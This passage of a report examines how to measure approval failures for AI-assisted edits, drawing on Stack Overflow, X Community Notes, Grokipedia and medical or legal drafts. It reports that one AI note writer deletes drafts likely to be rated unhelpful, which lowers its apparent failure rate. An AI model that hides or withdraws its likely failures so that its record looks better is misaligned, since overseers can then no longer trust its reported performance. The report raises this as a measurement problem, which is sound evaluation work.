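Later rollbacks would matter more if the site relaxed its approval rule. Shanto and colleagues built a model that estimates each edit's risk of rejection, and they suggest that a platform could automatically accept low-risk edits after a waiting period. At one setting, the model sent 52.3% of edits to reviewers first, including 80.8% of those that reviewers had rejected. Given the overall rejection rate, reviewers would have rejected about 6% of the remaining low-risk edits. If the site published the low-risk edits automatically, a later reader would be the first person to check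 them.

The Stack Overflow data end six months after ChatGPT's release and don't record which edits an AI wrote. They could therefore provide an approval failure rate for edits in general, but not for AI-written edits.

### Community Notes: public ratings and partisan reversals

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm displays a note if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI programs have been able to propose notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached display in June 2026. The record is unusually good because X labels AI notes for raters and publishes the ratings.

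Users can keep rating a Community Note on X after it is displayed, and the note disappears if it loses its helpful status. These disappearances seem like a good measure of how often approval fails. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes (30.2%) later disappeared. Those notes date from December 2022 to June 2024, before AI writers were introduced.

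Many of those notes may have been accurate. Ratings surged once a note was displayed. People with views similar to the writer's supported it, while people with opposing views increasingly voted against it. Chuai and colleagues estimate that this polarisation contributed substantially to the disappearances. The later reviewers were independent of the first, but many were probably reacting to whose side the note seemed to help. An evaluator would have to check a sample of the vanished notes against their sources before calling any of them approval failures.

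Corrections also tend to come late. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), notes that lost their helpful status within 48 hours of display typically did so after 15.5 hours. Because 65.9% of those posts' views occurred while the note was showing, removing a wrong note would have come too late to help most readers.

Unequal attention also distorts the comparison between AI and human notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months. Of its 1,614 notes, 13.07% were displayed, compared with 18.02% of human notes on the same posts. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

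Li and Bakker then kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. Among those raters, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. An evaluator could apply the same idea to reverts by comparing AI-suggested and ordinary edits that the same patroller is known to have looked at, for instance because the patroller marked them as patrolled or reverted them.

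An AI writer can also withdraw a note before raters decide on it. The largest AI writer checks the ratings every minute and deletes a note that seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time but makes the official failure rate look lower. If 10 of 100 notes were going to be rated unhelpful and the writer deleted 8 of them first, about 2% of the remaining notes would fail instead of 10%. Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted notes and unhelpful ones together as low quality. Evaluators of other tools should also keep withdrawn drafts in the total.

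In February 2026, X introduced another arrangement, in which an AI drafts a note and then revises it in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Revision made the notes more helpful on the whole, and suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim helped most. But the notes were displayed less often than those written by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part.

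Each accepted suggestion creates a new note with its own identifier. Unless an evaluator links the versions, a false claim that volunteers corrected in the second version could look like one abandoned note and one successful note. A note's status also locks after two weeks without changes, which limits any observation window.

### Grokipedia: an AI as the approver

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia, launched in October 2025, whose articles are copied from Wikipedia or rewritten by the AI model Grok. Registered users can propose changes, and a language model rather than a human editor decides whether to accept them and explains its decision, according to Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*.

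An approval failure rate would therefore measure how well the AI judges people's edits. But users can't undo a change themselves as they can on Wikipedia, and anyone who finds an error has to propose a correction to the same AI reviewer. If the reviewer accepted a false claim because it misjudged a source, it may well reject the correction for the same reason. Reversals could then be rare because the AI judges consistently, even if its judgements are wrong.

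Readers and editors pay less attention to the pages where their scrutiny would be most useful. Hadad and colleagues found that, other things being equal, Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with fewer views and to keep Wikipedia's text on popular ones. In the first weeks of editing, contributors concentrated on subjects such as Elon Musk, his companies and long-running controversies.

A notice at the foot of each copied article at least helps separate copied text from rewritten text. An evaluator could have people check a random sample of accepted changes against sources. Checking a sample of rejected proposals as well would show how often the AI turned down a valid correction.

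### Medical notes and legal drafts

None of the studies above followed medical or legal documents, so we can judge the use of amendments there only by the five conditions. These documents meet most of those conditions poorly.

After a doctor signs an AI-drafted consultation note, the next person to read it closely may be the same doctor, months later, and nobody else may remember what the patient said. Privacy rules keep outsiders from reading the record. A colleague who notices a mistake may write the correct information in a new note and leave the old one unchanged. If the mistake is a wrong dose or a missing allergy, the patient may come to harm before anyone reads the note again.

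A low number of amendments would then be almost meaningless. Suppose two clinics each sign 10,000 AI-drafted notes, and 300 in each have a serious fault. At the first clinic, people find and amend 5% of the faulty notes, or 15. At the second, which encourages patients to read their notes, people find and amend 20%, or 60. The second clinic appears four times worse, although it has corrected more of its mistakes. Both counts would need to exclude amendments that only add a late test result.

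Legal documents vary more in how likely later checks are to expose errors. The opposing lawyer reads a court brief independently, has a strong motive to find faults, and should catch errors such as invented case citations. Corrections may then appear in the public file. A contract gets no comparable test unless the parties have a dispute. A badly drafted clause can go unnoticed for ten years, so counting only corrections made within 30 days would make nearly every contract look sound. Even if a dispute arises, a private settlement may keep the fault out of any record.

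In both fields, a random audit before or soon after signing is a better measure of oversight. A second professional checks a sample of documents without knowing who approved each one, using any independent evidence available, such as the cited cases or a recording of the consultation made with consent. If the audit finds 9 serious faults in 300 documents, the estimated rate is 3%, give or take about 2 percentage points. Even if it finds none in 300, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%, which may be too high for prescriptions.

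The organisation should also keep the AI's original draft beside the signed version, so that the auditor can see which faults the approver removed, missed or introduced. Amendments are still useful as warnings. When somebody corrects a wrong dose in one note, the clinic can search for the same error in other notes from the same software without waiting for the amendment rate to rise.
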